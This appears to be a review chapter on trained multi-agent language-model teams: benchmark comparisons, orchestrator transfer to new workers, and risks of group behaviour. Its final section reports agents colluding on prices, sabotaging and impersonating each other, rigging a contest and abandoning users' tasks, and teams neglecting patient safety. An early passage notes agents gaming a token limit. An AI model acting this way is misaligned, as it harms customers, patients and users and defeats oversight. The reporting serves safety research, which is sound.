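The researchers trained each team with GRPO on maths and on code, using Qwen3 models of three sizes. Either all roles shared one adapter (a small set of trainable weights added to the fixed model), or each type of role had its own. They trained each of the 36 combinations once. Every agent received the reward for the team's final answer.

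All the teams performed better than their untrained versions. The table compares the teams that use separate adapters with a single model that was trained alone with GRPO and answers once. The last three columns show differences in percentage points.

| Task and model size | One trained model, % correct | Eval-Opt | Voting | Orch-Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 0.6B | 31.4 | +8.2 | −2.8 | +4.7 |
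| Maths, 1.7B | 49.9 | +7.6 | +1.0 | +5.5 |
| Maths, 4B | 66.6 | +8.6 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Code, 0.6B | 11.8 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +4.1 |
| Code, 1.7B | 19.4 | +3.3 | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| Code, 4B | 33.3 | −3.0 | −1.1 | +0.3 |

A team makes several calls per problem, so most of these leads could come from extra computation. Zeng and colleagues therefore filled every role of the untrained team with the model that had been trained alone. The resulting teams matched or beat the jointly trained Voting and Orch-Workers teams. On maths at 4B, for example, using a team helped, but training its members together worked less well than training one model alone. The jointly trained Voting team scored 1.6 points higher than a single answer but 2.8 points lower than a Voting team built from the model trained alone.

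Only Eval-Opt with separate adapters beat this stricter baseline, on maths at every size and on code at the two smaller sizes. On maths, its agents had learned to work together to get around the limit of 5,120 tokens per answer. The generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when it was likely to be right, and the evaluator learned to send unfinished attempts back. At 1.7B, the evaluator returned 683 of 756 wrong attempts that had hit the limit, but only 2 of 99 wrong attempts that were finished, so it was hardly checking the maths. At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule of returning every unfinished attempt worked about as well, and allowing the single model a longer answer closed most of the gap between it and the team.

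Sharing one adapter usually gave worse results. With a 4B model on maths, the shared Voting team scored 7.2 points below a single answer. The training loss averages over the tokens in each output, so an aggregator's short verdict can have as much influence as a long solution, and the agents that solve the problems learn slowly. Reweighting the loss fixed this, and the shared adapter then peaked as high as separate ones.

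In the setup with separate adapters, the three voters shared one adapter that received three updates in each training step, and in long runs it could drift until accuracy fell. Merging the three updates into one delayed the decline. A comparison between a team and a single agent can therefore depend on training details like this as well as on the team's structure.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

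Maths problems and questions with short answers give a team little work to divide. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested tasks that require many steps with tools. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks. In independent teams, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams have an orchestrator, decentralised teams debate, and hybrid teams combine the two.

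| Benchmark | One agent, % | Best team, % | Change | Worst team, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | +1.7% | −19.2% |
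| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change was −0.3 per cent, but the effect depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, one agent can read a company's filings while others study the news and the company's operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs did not need separate agents.

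Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents helped less when a single agent already did well. In their regression, with the other factors held fixed, the effect of a larger team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, rescaled so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, or about 45 per cent correct. The 0.040 is itself uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be some distance from 45 per cent. WorkBench is an exception, because debate helped there although the single agent already scored 62.9. In the version published in 2026, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the researchers call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal law. It predicted the effect of a team correctly in 94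 per cent of the configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

The comparison gave the teams and the single agent the same maximum number of reasoning rounds, but the teams used about 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. This makes the teams' losses more convincing and their gains less convincing. The results for software repair and the command line also come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so one task changes a score by 5 points.

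Tests with newer models show similar limits. *The More the Better?* (2026) tested models on finding defects in a financial review. The team used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens as the single agent. With three of the four models, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the hidden defects but raised more false alarms. As a result, balanced accuracy, which weights missed defects and false alarms equally, changed by at most 2 points. The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught every defect alone, while its team missed two and raised 15 more false alarms. In software, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

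### A team that beat the routing oracle

The strongest result in favour of teams comes from some of the researchers who had earlier found that teams hold their experts back. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) let a fixed team learn how to organise its discussions. Their method is an evolutionary search over written strategies, which specify who takes part in each phase of a discussion, in what role, for how many rounds, and who sees the result. It doesn't use reinforcement learning or change any model's weights.

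The mathematics team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. It learned from only 15 problems from AIME 2024:

1. For each problem, o3-mini read the transcripts of earlier discussions and proposed up to three changed strategies, over six rounds.
2. The team tried each one. If a strategy solved the problem, the team tested it on five others.
3. The researchers kept a set of ten strategies that complemented each other, after removing any that contained hints about particular problems.

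On a new problem, the team runs all ten strategies and o3-mini picks the answer with the soundest written reasoning. The table gives accuracies in per cent. HMMT is a harder mathematics competition. In the second row, a single agent, o3-mini, plays every role in the same ten strategies and uses roughly as much total computation as the team.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 | Physics | Average |
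|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest member | 64.4 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 26.3 | 71.1 | 48.8 |
| One agent, equal computation | 74.0 | 43.3 | 68.5 | 39.4 | 68.4 | 58.7 |
| Routing oracle | 73.3 | 51.1 | 57.8 | 36.4 | 76.6 | 59.0 |
| Team | 84.7 | 60.8 | 71.2 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 66.7 |

The strategies transferred unchanged from AIME 2024 to four other problem sets, including physics, although the team only tied with the single agent on HMMT. On one HMMT problem, all three models first gave wrong answers. In the discussion, o3-mini contributed the key idea but miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count, and Claude checked the result.

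The team beat the oracle, but the comparison was uneven because the team ran ten whole discussions while the oracle chose among the members' separate answers. The single agent with equal computation also beat the oracle on three of the five sets, with no other model to talk to. Comparing 66.7 with 58.7 is therefore more informative.

Using different models seems to account for much of that 8-point lead. Three copies of o3-mini using the same strategies averaged 56.0, which is lower than the score of one o3-mini playing every role. Pappu and colleagues did not test giving the same judge many independent answers from all three models. That test would show how much of the lead comes from the discussion and how much from using three different models.

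A second team, which learned from 25 science questions, gained much less. It averaged 72.8 per cent over three tests of knowledge and logic, compared with 72.1 for one agent with equal computation and 79.6 for the oracle. At least one of its ten strategies produced a correct answer on 87.9 per cent of problems, but the judge often picked another. Teams gained most over their strongest member on benchmarks where outside models could best tell correct reasoning from incorrect (a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight benchmarks), which is easier to do with proofs than with facts.

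### Which comparison supports which claim

Equal cost can mean equal tokens, calls, money or time, and a team may use the same amount as a single agent by one measure but not by another. For such cases, *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes crediting a team with a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of the chosen resource. It would rule out a gain if a baseline used no more of that resource than the team and did as well or better.

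Debate among agents can do worse than a simple vote that uses less computation. In a debate, five agents each answer a question, read one another's answers, and answer again. A vote on their first answers always uses less computation because it skips the later steps. In one set of 14 comparisons that *PACE* re-examines, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, debate 71.5 per cent and the vote 74.7 per cent.

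The number of independent answers that uses as many tokens as a debate is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

for K agents and T rounds, if each agent reads only the previous round's messages. Here r is the length of an answer as a share of prompt and answer together. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, k is 15 + 20 = 35, so a fair opponent gets 35 answers and a vote, not five.

By this rule, the self-organising mathematics team has a real gain over a single o3-mini with about the same budget. It is unclear whether the Conductor's lead over GPT-5 also counts as a real gain, because GPT-5 answered only once. The centralised team's gain in financial analysis counts if the budget is measured in reasoning rounds, but not if it is measured in tokens.

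Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule to 516 team configurations from nine studies. In 356 of them, a baseline that used no more resources did at least as well as the team. The team was ahead of a fair baseline in 51, and 109 were undecided. Against sampled or matched baselines, the teams were 4.2 points behind on average. These figures don't show how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. The nine studies include Tran and Kiela's, so this analysis doesn't independently confirm their results. It also includes only the software repair and command-line tasks from Kim and colleagues, which leaves out their large gain in finance.

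*PACE* names three conditions in which communication could help: the agents hold different information, an outside check can reject bad changes, or the models make different errors. The mixed mathematics team fits the third condition. Different information is not enough by itself, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found in a test with Llama 3.1 8B. Five copies each received part of the evidence for choosing among four candidates. After a debate, they chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, which was better than a vote without discussion but worse than guessing. One copy given all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

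## Whether a learned team still works with new tasks and new models

Suppose the night manager has learned that robot 3 is the best picker and works well with robot 7. If the warehouse starts to stock frozen food, some of that knowledge may still apply. If the owner buys new robots and reuses the old numbers, the knowledge does harm, because the manager will keep sending the new robot 3 to pick. Orchestrators of language models face both new tasks and new models. New models are the more pressing problem, since developers release them every few months.

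### What can transfer

Some training methods for language-model teams, such as MAGRPO and C3, adapt earlier methods from games and robotics. But these teams learned their policies from scratch, so their success doesn't show whether a trained team still works with new tasks or models. The regression by Kim and colleagues doesn't show this either. It predicts whether a team will help on a new benchmark, but it isn't a trained team.

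A test of whether a learned team transfers keeps the trained policy fixed and changes either the tasks or the workers. Sequential Agent Tuning swapped team members but continued training after each swap, so those swaps don't test transfer.

The result should also be compared with three baselines. If an orchestrator scores 60 per cent on a new task and its best worker alone scores 62, it is no longer worth using, even if it beats every other orchestrator. Comparing it with an untrained orchestrator shows how much the training contributed, and comparing it with one trained on the new task or workers shows how much performance was lost because of the change.

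### New tasks with the same workers

The Conductor's advantage over its workers evidently didn't depend on familiar tasks, though some of it may come from its extra calls. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with the best worker on each benchmark. With full reasoning budgets, it led by an average of 1.9 points on the three benchmarks outside its training and 1.1 on the other four. With tight budgets, it led by 9.4 and 3.9 points. Much of the 9.4-point lead comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The Conductor's score there corresponds to 20 correct answers, and the best workers' to 14. The self-organising mathematics team's discussion strategies also carried over to new problem sets, again with the same models.

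*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks. Its 7-billion-parameter orchestrator either answers a question itself or splits it into parts and gives each one a worker and a type of action, such as searching the web or running a program. The orchestrator learned first from 61,201 successful runs by stronger orchestrators, then through a version of GRPO on 2,976 problems that those orchestrators had failed to solve.

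The Uno-Orchestra paper groups 13 benchmarks into three levels of similarity to the training data. Uno-Orchestra beat its rivals at every level, by the largest margin on the least familiar tasks. That margin could also reflect poor transfer by the rivals, so Uno-Orchestra's own scores before and after training are better evidence. Training raised its score on SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, from 42.0 to 81.8 per cent. Apart from the test sets themselves, the listed data sources include programming contests but no software repair.

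Uno-Orchestra averaged 77.0 per cent over the 13 benchmarks, about 11 points more than AgentOrchestra, the strongest rival. Claude Opus, one of its workers, came much closer when it answered alone, averaging 74.3 per cent in a separate summary whose averages differ slightly from the main ones. The clearest gain is in cost, since Uno-Orchestra cost about $0.10 per question and Opus cost $5.58.

Uno-Orchestra did much worse when a competing group ran it. In *EvoRouter*, Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it with a pool of five other models. It averaged 50.8 per cent on 19 datasets and 57.6 per cent on two more, while the best single model in the pool scored 55.2 and 63.7 per cent. Each group had its own system to promote, so neither comparison is neutral.

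Some orchestrators need additions before they can attempt a new kind of task. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentConductor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to choose the roles and links in a team of programming agents. The reward is 1.5 for a program that passes all its tests, 1.0 for one that gives a wrong answer and 0.6 for one that doesn't compile. The limits on team size (4, 7 or 10 agent calls for easy, medium and hard problems) also come from programming runs. Web research has no compiler errors and may need a team of a different size. According to Wang and colleagues, the trained orchestrator can handle new datasets unchanged, but new types of task require extra roles and a little more training. A good score after such changes would show that the system is easy to extend, which is a weaker claim than that its learned skills transfer to new types of task.

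Choosing among ready-made teams is easier than designing a new one for every question. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *CB-Orchestrator*, first build a pool of workflows, which are programs that specify a series of model calls, and then learn which one to use. They treat the choice as a contextual bandit, the one-step case of reinforcement learning. The selector receives a question, picks a workflow and gets a reward, and there is no later state to consider. After a period of random choices, it picks the workflow with the highest value of

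f(x) + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x combines numerical representations of the question's text and the workflow's code, and f(x) is the predicted reward. A records the combinations already tried, and the second term is larger for combinations unlike them. α sets how much the selector explores.

Since x describes content rather than an identity, the selector can score new questions and workflows. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that similar questions need similar workflows, and the score is useful only if that is true. School arithmetic and competition problems are both mathematics, but one pass may be enough for arithmetic while competition problems need checking. The main results don't test whether the selector works when moved from one kind of problem to another, because the training and test questions come from the same benchmark. On four sets of maths and coding problems, the method averaged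 81.4 per cent, compared with 73.2 per cent for direct answers from GPT-4o-mini, which runs every workflow.

The label "out of distribution" can cover fairly small changes. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, apply it to LiveCodeBench, although their training data included two other sets of programming-contest problems. LiveCodeBench is therefore a test on new problems of a familiar kind, which is easier than a test on a new kind of task.

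### Familiar workers in new combinations

The Conductor normally had all seven of its workers available, and it seldom used the weaker ones. To make it more flexible, Nielsen and colleagues gave it a short second round of training in which it could use only a random subset of the workers for each question. They then tested it with only the open models, and separately with only the closed ones.

The Conductor did as well as before with the closed models. With the open models, which had been of little use to it until then, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10 per cent under tight reasoning budgets. A user who can't send data to a commercial provider could therefore still benefit from the Conductor.

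The experiment shows that the Conductor can manage without some of the workers it trained with. All seven workers had taken part in training, so the experiment didn't test unfamiliar ones, and the paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes this as adapting to "arbitrary sets" of agents.

### Four workers the Conductor had never used

Wu and Lu ran that test in October 2026, to compare the Conductor with their own system, DeOrch. DeOrch has a planner that knows nothing about individual workers and a separate matcher that does. They handle a task in four steps:

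1. The planner, a model with 8 billion parameters, splits the task into subtasks.
2. For each subtask, the matcher returns six numbers about the pool as a whole. They include the best worker's estimated success rate and the share of its likely failures that a second worker would cover.
3. The planner decides how to handle each subtask and how many workers to use. It can choose a single worker, a combination of several answers, a debate, a choice among candidates, or a review.
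4. The matcher picks the workers.

The matcher's knowledge comes from 55,676 probe questions, each of which every worker attempts once. Its estimate of how well worker w suits subtask s is

u(w, s) = Σ αⱼ(s) oⱼ(w)

where oⱼ is 1 if the worker solved probe j and 0 if it failed. The weights αⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for probes that resemble the subtask. Suppose only three probes are relevant, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A worker that solved the first and third scores 0.7. One that solved only the second scores 0.3, but it covers exactly what the other worker can't do, so the two make a good pair. To add a new model to the pool, the user only has to run it on the probes.

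In training, the planner tries eight ways of splitting each task and eight ways of handling each split. The algorithm compares the handling choices only within the same split, and judges the split by their average success. A good split therefore loses less credit when the planner chooses poor workers for one subtask.

Wu and Lu trained both systems with six small open models, then replaced all six with four others and did no further training. The table gives the average score in per cent over eight benchmarks:

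| System | Six training workers | Four new workers |
|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| All workers separately, answers combined by the strongest | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Conductor | 44.0 | 40.9 |
| DeOrch | 51.5 | 50.2 |

The new workers were slightly better than the old ones, both alone and together, yet the Conductor's score fell by 3.1 points. Its lead over the best single worker dropped from 4.8 points to 0.1. The biggest loss was on a set of disguised planning puzzles, where the Conductor fell from 38.0 to 23.7 per cent while the best single worker rose from 19.4 to 29.0. The Conductor may have kept sending these puzzles to the worker number that used to belong to a good planner.

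DeOrch's lead over running every worker and combining the answers also fell, from 5.5 points to 2.7. That is still a useful margin, and on the original pool DeOrch used little more than half as many tokens as that baseline.

The test was hard on the Conductor because its prompt refers to workers only by number, and Wu and Lu gave the new workers the old numbers. The size of the pool was the only sign that anything had changed. Wu and Lu report that they retrained the Conductor by its "original procedure", but not whether this included training on random subsets of the workers, which was a separate stage in the original work. That stage might have helped the Conductor handle the smaller pool of four, which would otherwise have been unfamiliar. But if each model kept its number from one subset to the next, the stage would not have taught the Conductor that a number could refer to a different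 model.

The paper doesn't include a Conductor retrained on the four new workers, so it's unclear how much of the loss was avoidable. The swap was also fairly mild, because all four replacements belong to model families already in the training pool (Gemma, Qwen, Granite and Ministral). DeOrch might lose more with unrelated models.

### Replacing models, collaboration modes and skills together

EvoRouter's router writes a full team plan, including each agent's model, skill and subtask, the number of rounds, and a collaboration mode such as debate. During training, another language model regularly compares successful and failed runs and writes conditional rules, for example about when extra rounds stop helping. The router learns through reinforcement learning with a penalty for computation, and a teacher model that is given these rules and the result of the run also guides its choice of tokens.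 After training, the router writes its plans without the rules.

Xiao and colleagues kept this router fixed and replaced everything it could choose from. Three newer models, two from the Qwen3.8 series and Kimi-K2.8, took the place of Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5. Two new collaboration modes replaced the original six, and the skills were new too. The table shows EvoRouter's lead, in percentage points, over MasRouter (another trained router) and over a version of EvoRouter trained without the rules:

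| Comparison | Tasks | Original resources | New resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasRouter | Familiar | 7.23 | 3.85 |
| MasRouter | Unfamiliar | 13.34 | 7.47 |
| EvoRouter without rules | Familiar | 4.15 | 5.77 |
| EvoRouter without rules | Unfamiliar | 3.74 | 11.47 |

EvoRouter stayed ahead of MasRouter and used less computation, but its lead fell by almost half. The rules helped more after the change, especially on unfamiliar tasks. This may be because a rule such as "more rounds stop helping at some point" applies to many models, while a router trained on rewards alone learns only which particular choices worked.

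Because the models, modes and skills all changed at once, the experiment can't show which change caused most of the drop in performance. Beating other routers also doesn't establish that the team was better than the best new model working alone, which is the comparison that revealed the Conductor's loss.

### Why a learned team stops fitting

An orchestrator that identifies its workers only by number has to memorise what each one is good at. This resembles the private conventions in zero-shot coordination, where "lever 3" has a meaning only for the pair that trained together. Such knowledge is useful as long as the pool stays the same. When Nielsen and colleagues used GPT-5 for every job in the Conductor's plans, the average score over AIME, BigCodeBench and GPQA was 69.8 per cent, compared with 68.6 for GPT-5 alone and 72.9 for the Conductor with its full pool. About 3 of the Conductor's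 4 points of advantage therefore came from using different workers, and this part is most at risk when the pool changes.

General knowledge about models is a poor substitute for training the orchestrator. Nielsen and colleagues also had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro direct the team without special training. With the three strongest workers, Gemini matched the Conductor on AIME and GPQA but scored only 70.3 per cent on LiveCodeBench, against the Conductor's 83.9. Both untrained orchestrators relied on incorrect information about the models' strengths. For example, they didn't account for Claude being weaker at these programming problems.

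A worker's strengths also depend on the task and on how the team is organised, so a new model can be stronger overall and still be unsuited to its predecessor's job. The Conductor learned to have Gemini and Claude plan the LiveCodeBench solutions and GPT-5 write the final code. On BigCodeBench, which it had not trained on, GPT-5 sometimes broke the strict format rules when it was the final checker, and the much smaller Qwen3-32B did that job better. Xiao and colleagues compared two Qwen3.5 models and found that the larger one did better when all the agents exchanged messages, but in a debate the smaller one did better and used 80 per cent less computation.

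Instructions may also be fitted to particular workers, though the evidence for this is thinner. Retraining the Conductor with a plain request to solve the question in place of its own instructions lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 64.3 to 58.6 per cent under tight budgets. Its scores on the other three benchmarks fell by less than a point. Wording clearly matters for complicated programming tasks, but testing whether good wording carries over would require giving the same instructions to old and new models. The version with GPT-5 in every role comes close to such a test, and its small gain over GPT-5 alone suggests that some of the planning carries over, but GPT-5 had been in the training pool.

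### Designs that help

Uno-Orchestra gives its workers anonymous labels and reshuffles them for every training task, much as Other-Play relabels the levers. The orchestrator therefore can't memorise that worker 3 is good at mathematics. Removing this restriction from an earlier version raised accuracy by less than one point in each domain but increased the cost per question from $0.16 to $0.82. Cui and colleagues conclude that an orchestrator will use brand names as a shortcut if it can.

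Their system still beat R2-Reasoner, another trained router, when both used a weaker pool of mostly Qwen2.5 models. This comparison is less convincing because R2-Reasoner's listed cost is exactly $0.3564 per question with both the strong and the weak pool, so one set of its results may come from the wrong pool. Testing the system against the best worker in the weak pool would have been more informative.

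An orchestrator can use written descriptions to judge a new worker when it arrives. Xiao and colleagues gave the same descriptions of the models, modes and skills to every router that could use them. Descriptions are easy to provide, but they can be wrong or out of date, and the untrained orchestrators above show that a model's reputation can be misleading.

Measuring the new worker is safer. SkillOrchestra does this for each skill in its reusable handbook, and DeOrch does it with probes. The probes took about 56,000 runs, while training DeOrch's planner took about 410,000 team runs, most of which involved several worker calls. Even the probes may not be worth running for a user with only a few hundred questions to answer.

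The probes are also less useful for unfamiliar tasks. When they included questions from the same source as the test, the worker chosen by the matcher was right 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.3 per cent for always using the strongest worker. When Wu and Lu removed that source from the probes, the figures were 75.5 and 75.3 per cent, so matching added almost nothing. A perfect selector would have scored 87.2 per cent.

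Much of DeOrch's success probably comes from how it splits tasks. With one worker per subtask, it still scored 50.4 per cent with the original pool, about a point below the full system, and made 1.7 calls per question instead of 5.4. A sensible way to divide a task depends less on which workers do the parts, and this may be the main reason DeOrch lost so little with new workers.

The matcher can also keep learning once the system is in use, by adjusting its estimates after each task according to whether the team succeeded. This raised the average from 51.3 to 52.9 per cent, but it took 15,000 tasks with known results, and the pool may have changed again by then.

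Varied examples seem to help with new tasks. The Conductor's prompt contains four sample plans. When it was trained with plans from tasks outside the training set, it scored 64.3 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 58.3 per cent when the plans came from the training tasks. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that familiar examples lead the model to copy a plan instead of looking for a better one.

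### From the models of 2025 to those of 2026

The Conductor's three strongest workers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all date from 2025. Anyone using it now would naturally replace them with current models, but neither of the October 2026 experiments tests that replacement. Wu and Lu retrained the Conductor on small open models before swapping them, and one of their replacements, Qwen3-14B, is from an older generation than the Qwen3.5 model in the original pool. EvoRouter's swap is closer to a real upgrade, but its original models, such as Qwen3.5 and GLM-5, were already from 2026.

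A direct test would give the unchanged 2025 Conductor workers from 2026, then compare it with the best new model alone at equal cost and with a Conductor retrained on the new pool. The old Conductor is more likely to lose to the best new model than to the retrained Conductor, because its lead over its own workers at full reasoning budgets was small enough that one better model could close it. Until someone runs this test, a user who upgrades the workers should compare the old orchestrator with the best new model before paying for the extra calls.

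## Unwanted coordination and conflict among language-model agents

A team can score well on its task and still cause harm that none of its members would cause alone. Suppose each warehouse robot may wait in front of the fire exit for at most ten seconds. If twelve robots stop there one after another, each follows the rule, but together they block the exit for two minutes. Safety researchers mostly study language models one at a time, so they can miss problems that arise only in groups.

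### Separate work and shared work

Agents have the fewest problems when they don't depend on each other's results. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The team had 45 agents, all running Claude Mythos Preview with identical prompts and a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

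| | Team with forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the projects | Core directories only |

Roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the core directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token when only flaws inside those directories are counted, so much of the team's lead may come from its freedom to search where flaws were easy to find. The team's agents did use the forum to specialise, and they built their own tools. The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

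Building one program together is harder, because one agent's change can break another's work. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to create a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, the teams running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only with Sonnet 5 did agents edit the same files and still merge most of their changes. Assigning roles or making one agent the chief executive had little effect, and every game was bad.

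Three months later, a much larger team succeeded at a task where a computer can check every step. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents with a shared database and several layers of safety controls reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof checker rejects a wrong step whichever agent wrote it, but no similar program can detect that a team's game is confusing.

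### Identical models make the same mistakes

A majority vote corrects errors only if the voters make different ones. If five agents are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 5.8 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, as often as a single agent.

Copies of one model can make surprisingly similar choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

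The similarity does more damage when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with little capacity and no way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. Asking more often makes sense for one agent but not for all of them at once, and one run produced 2.4 million requests with only 117 accepted jobs.

Agents can also coordinate in ways that harm people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents buy the same goods at the same wholesale price and resell them, each trying to maximise its own profit. In such a market, a seller normally gains by slightly undercutting the others, which pushes prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the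 penny, so banning private messages would not have prevented collusion. For the sellers, this is cooperation in a social dilemma, but customers pay higher prices, and their losses aren't counted in any seller's reward.

### Too much trust and too little

Anthropic tested how agents deal with a liar by having one agent make decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted what the other scouts reported. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent.

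Groups can also ignore a member who is right. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All of them know the same two points in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different point in favour of candidate B. Each agent sees two points for A and one for B, but together they have four points for B and two for A. In tasks built on this principle, run for 400 episodes per model, groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Unlike the teams that held back a known expert, these groups had no member who knew enough to decide alone.

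Reducing one of these two problems can worsen the other. An agent that distrusts every unusual report is harder to deceive, but it will also dismiss a teammate that has the decisive fact. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, studied a related problem in 720 episodes of a four-player version of Overcooked, in which one agent's behaviour went wrong. For example, its messages might stay cooperative while its actions did not match them. Teams coped better when a single message both named the agent and explained what it was doing wrong; noticing the problem was not enough. The researchers therefore recommend targeted suspicion rather than a general increase in suspicion.

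### Agents with clashing instructions

Agents can come into conflict just by following their instructions. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. It ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs and locked each other's accounts, and some disguised their own code as another agent's.

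With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Some of these truces followed aggressive behaviour, as Mythos agents often locked the others out first and reversed this later.

A truce did not always serve the users. In many cases, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, they held a performance contest between the programming languages, and the losing agents gave up the task their users had set. In one of these episodes, the agent writing in Rust had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust.

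### Does good behaviour carry over to a team?

Even when agents share one goal, a team can behave less ethically than a single copy of the same model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on ten consulting and two software tasks where a business goal conflicted with safety or ethics. Teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point ethics scale for consulting proposals.

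Refusals explain only about 22 per cent of the gap, which was still 2.27 points when all refusals were excluded. When a single agent refuses, the job ends, but in a team, the others stopped emailing the agents that refused and carried on without them. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to the division of work, because an agent with a narrow subtask tends to lose sight of ethical limits on the whole project.

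Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the mechanism and remedies. Each of their software teams had a manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The manager divided the task into eight modules, and the coders couldn't message each other.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95 per cent, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

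With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on another task.

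The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves to others a problem it would handle alone. They had a language model read the records of each sepsis run and note whether any agent tested the finished program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. The table shows how many percentage points more cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, before and after a regression controlled for those three behaviours.

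| Arrangement | Gain | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

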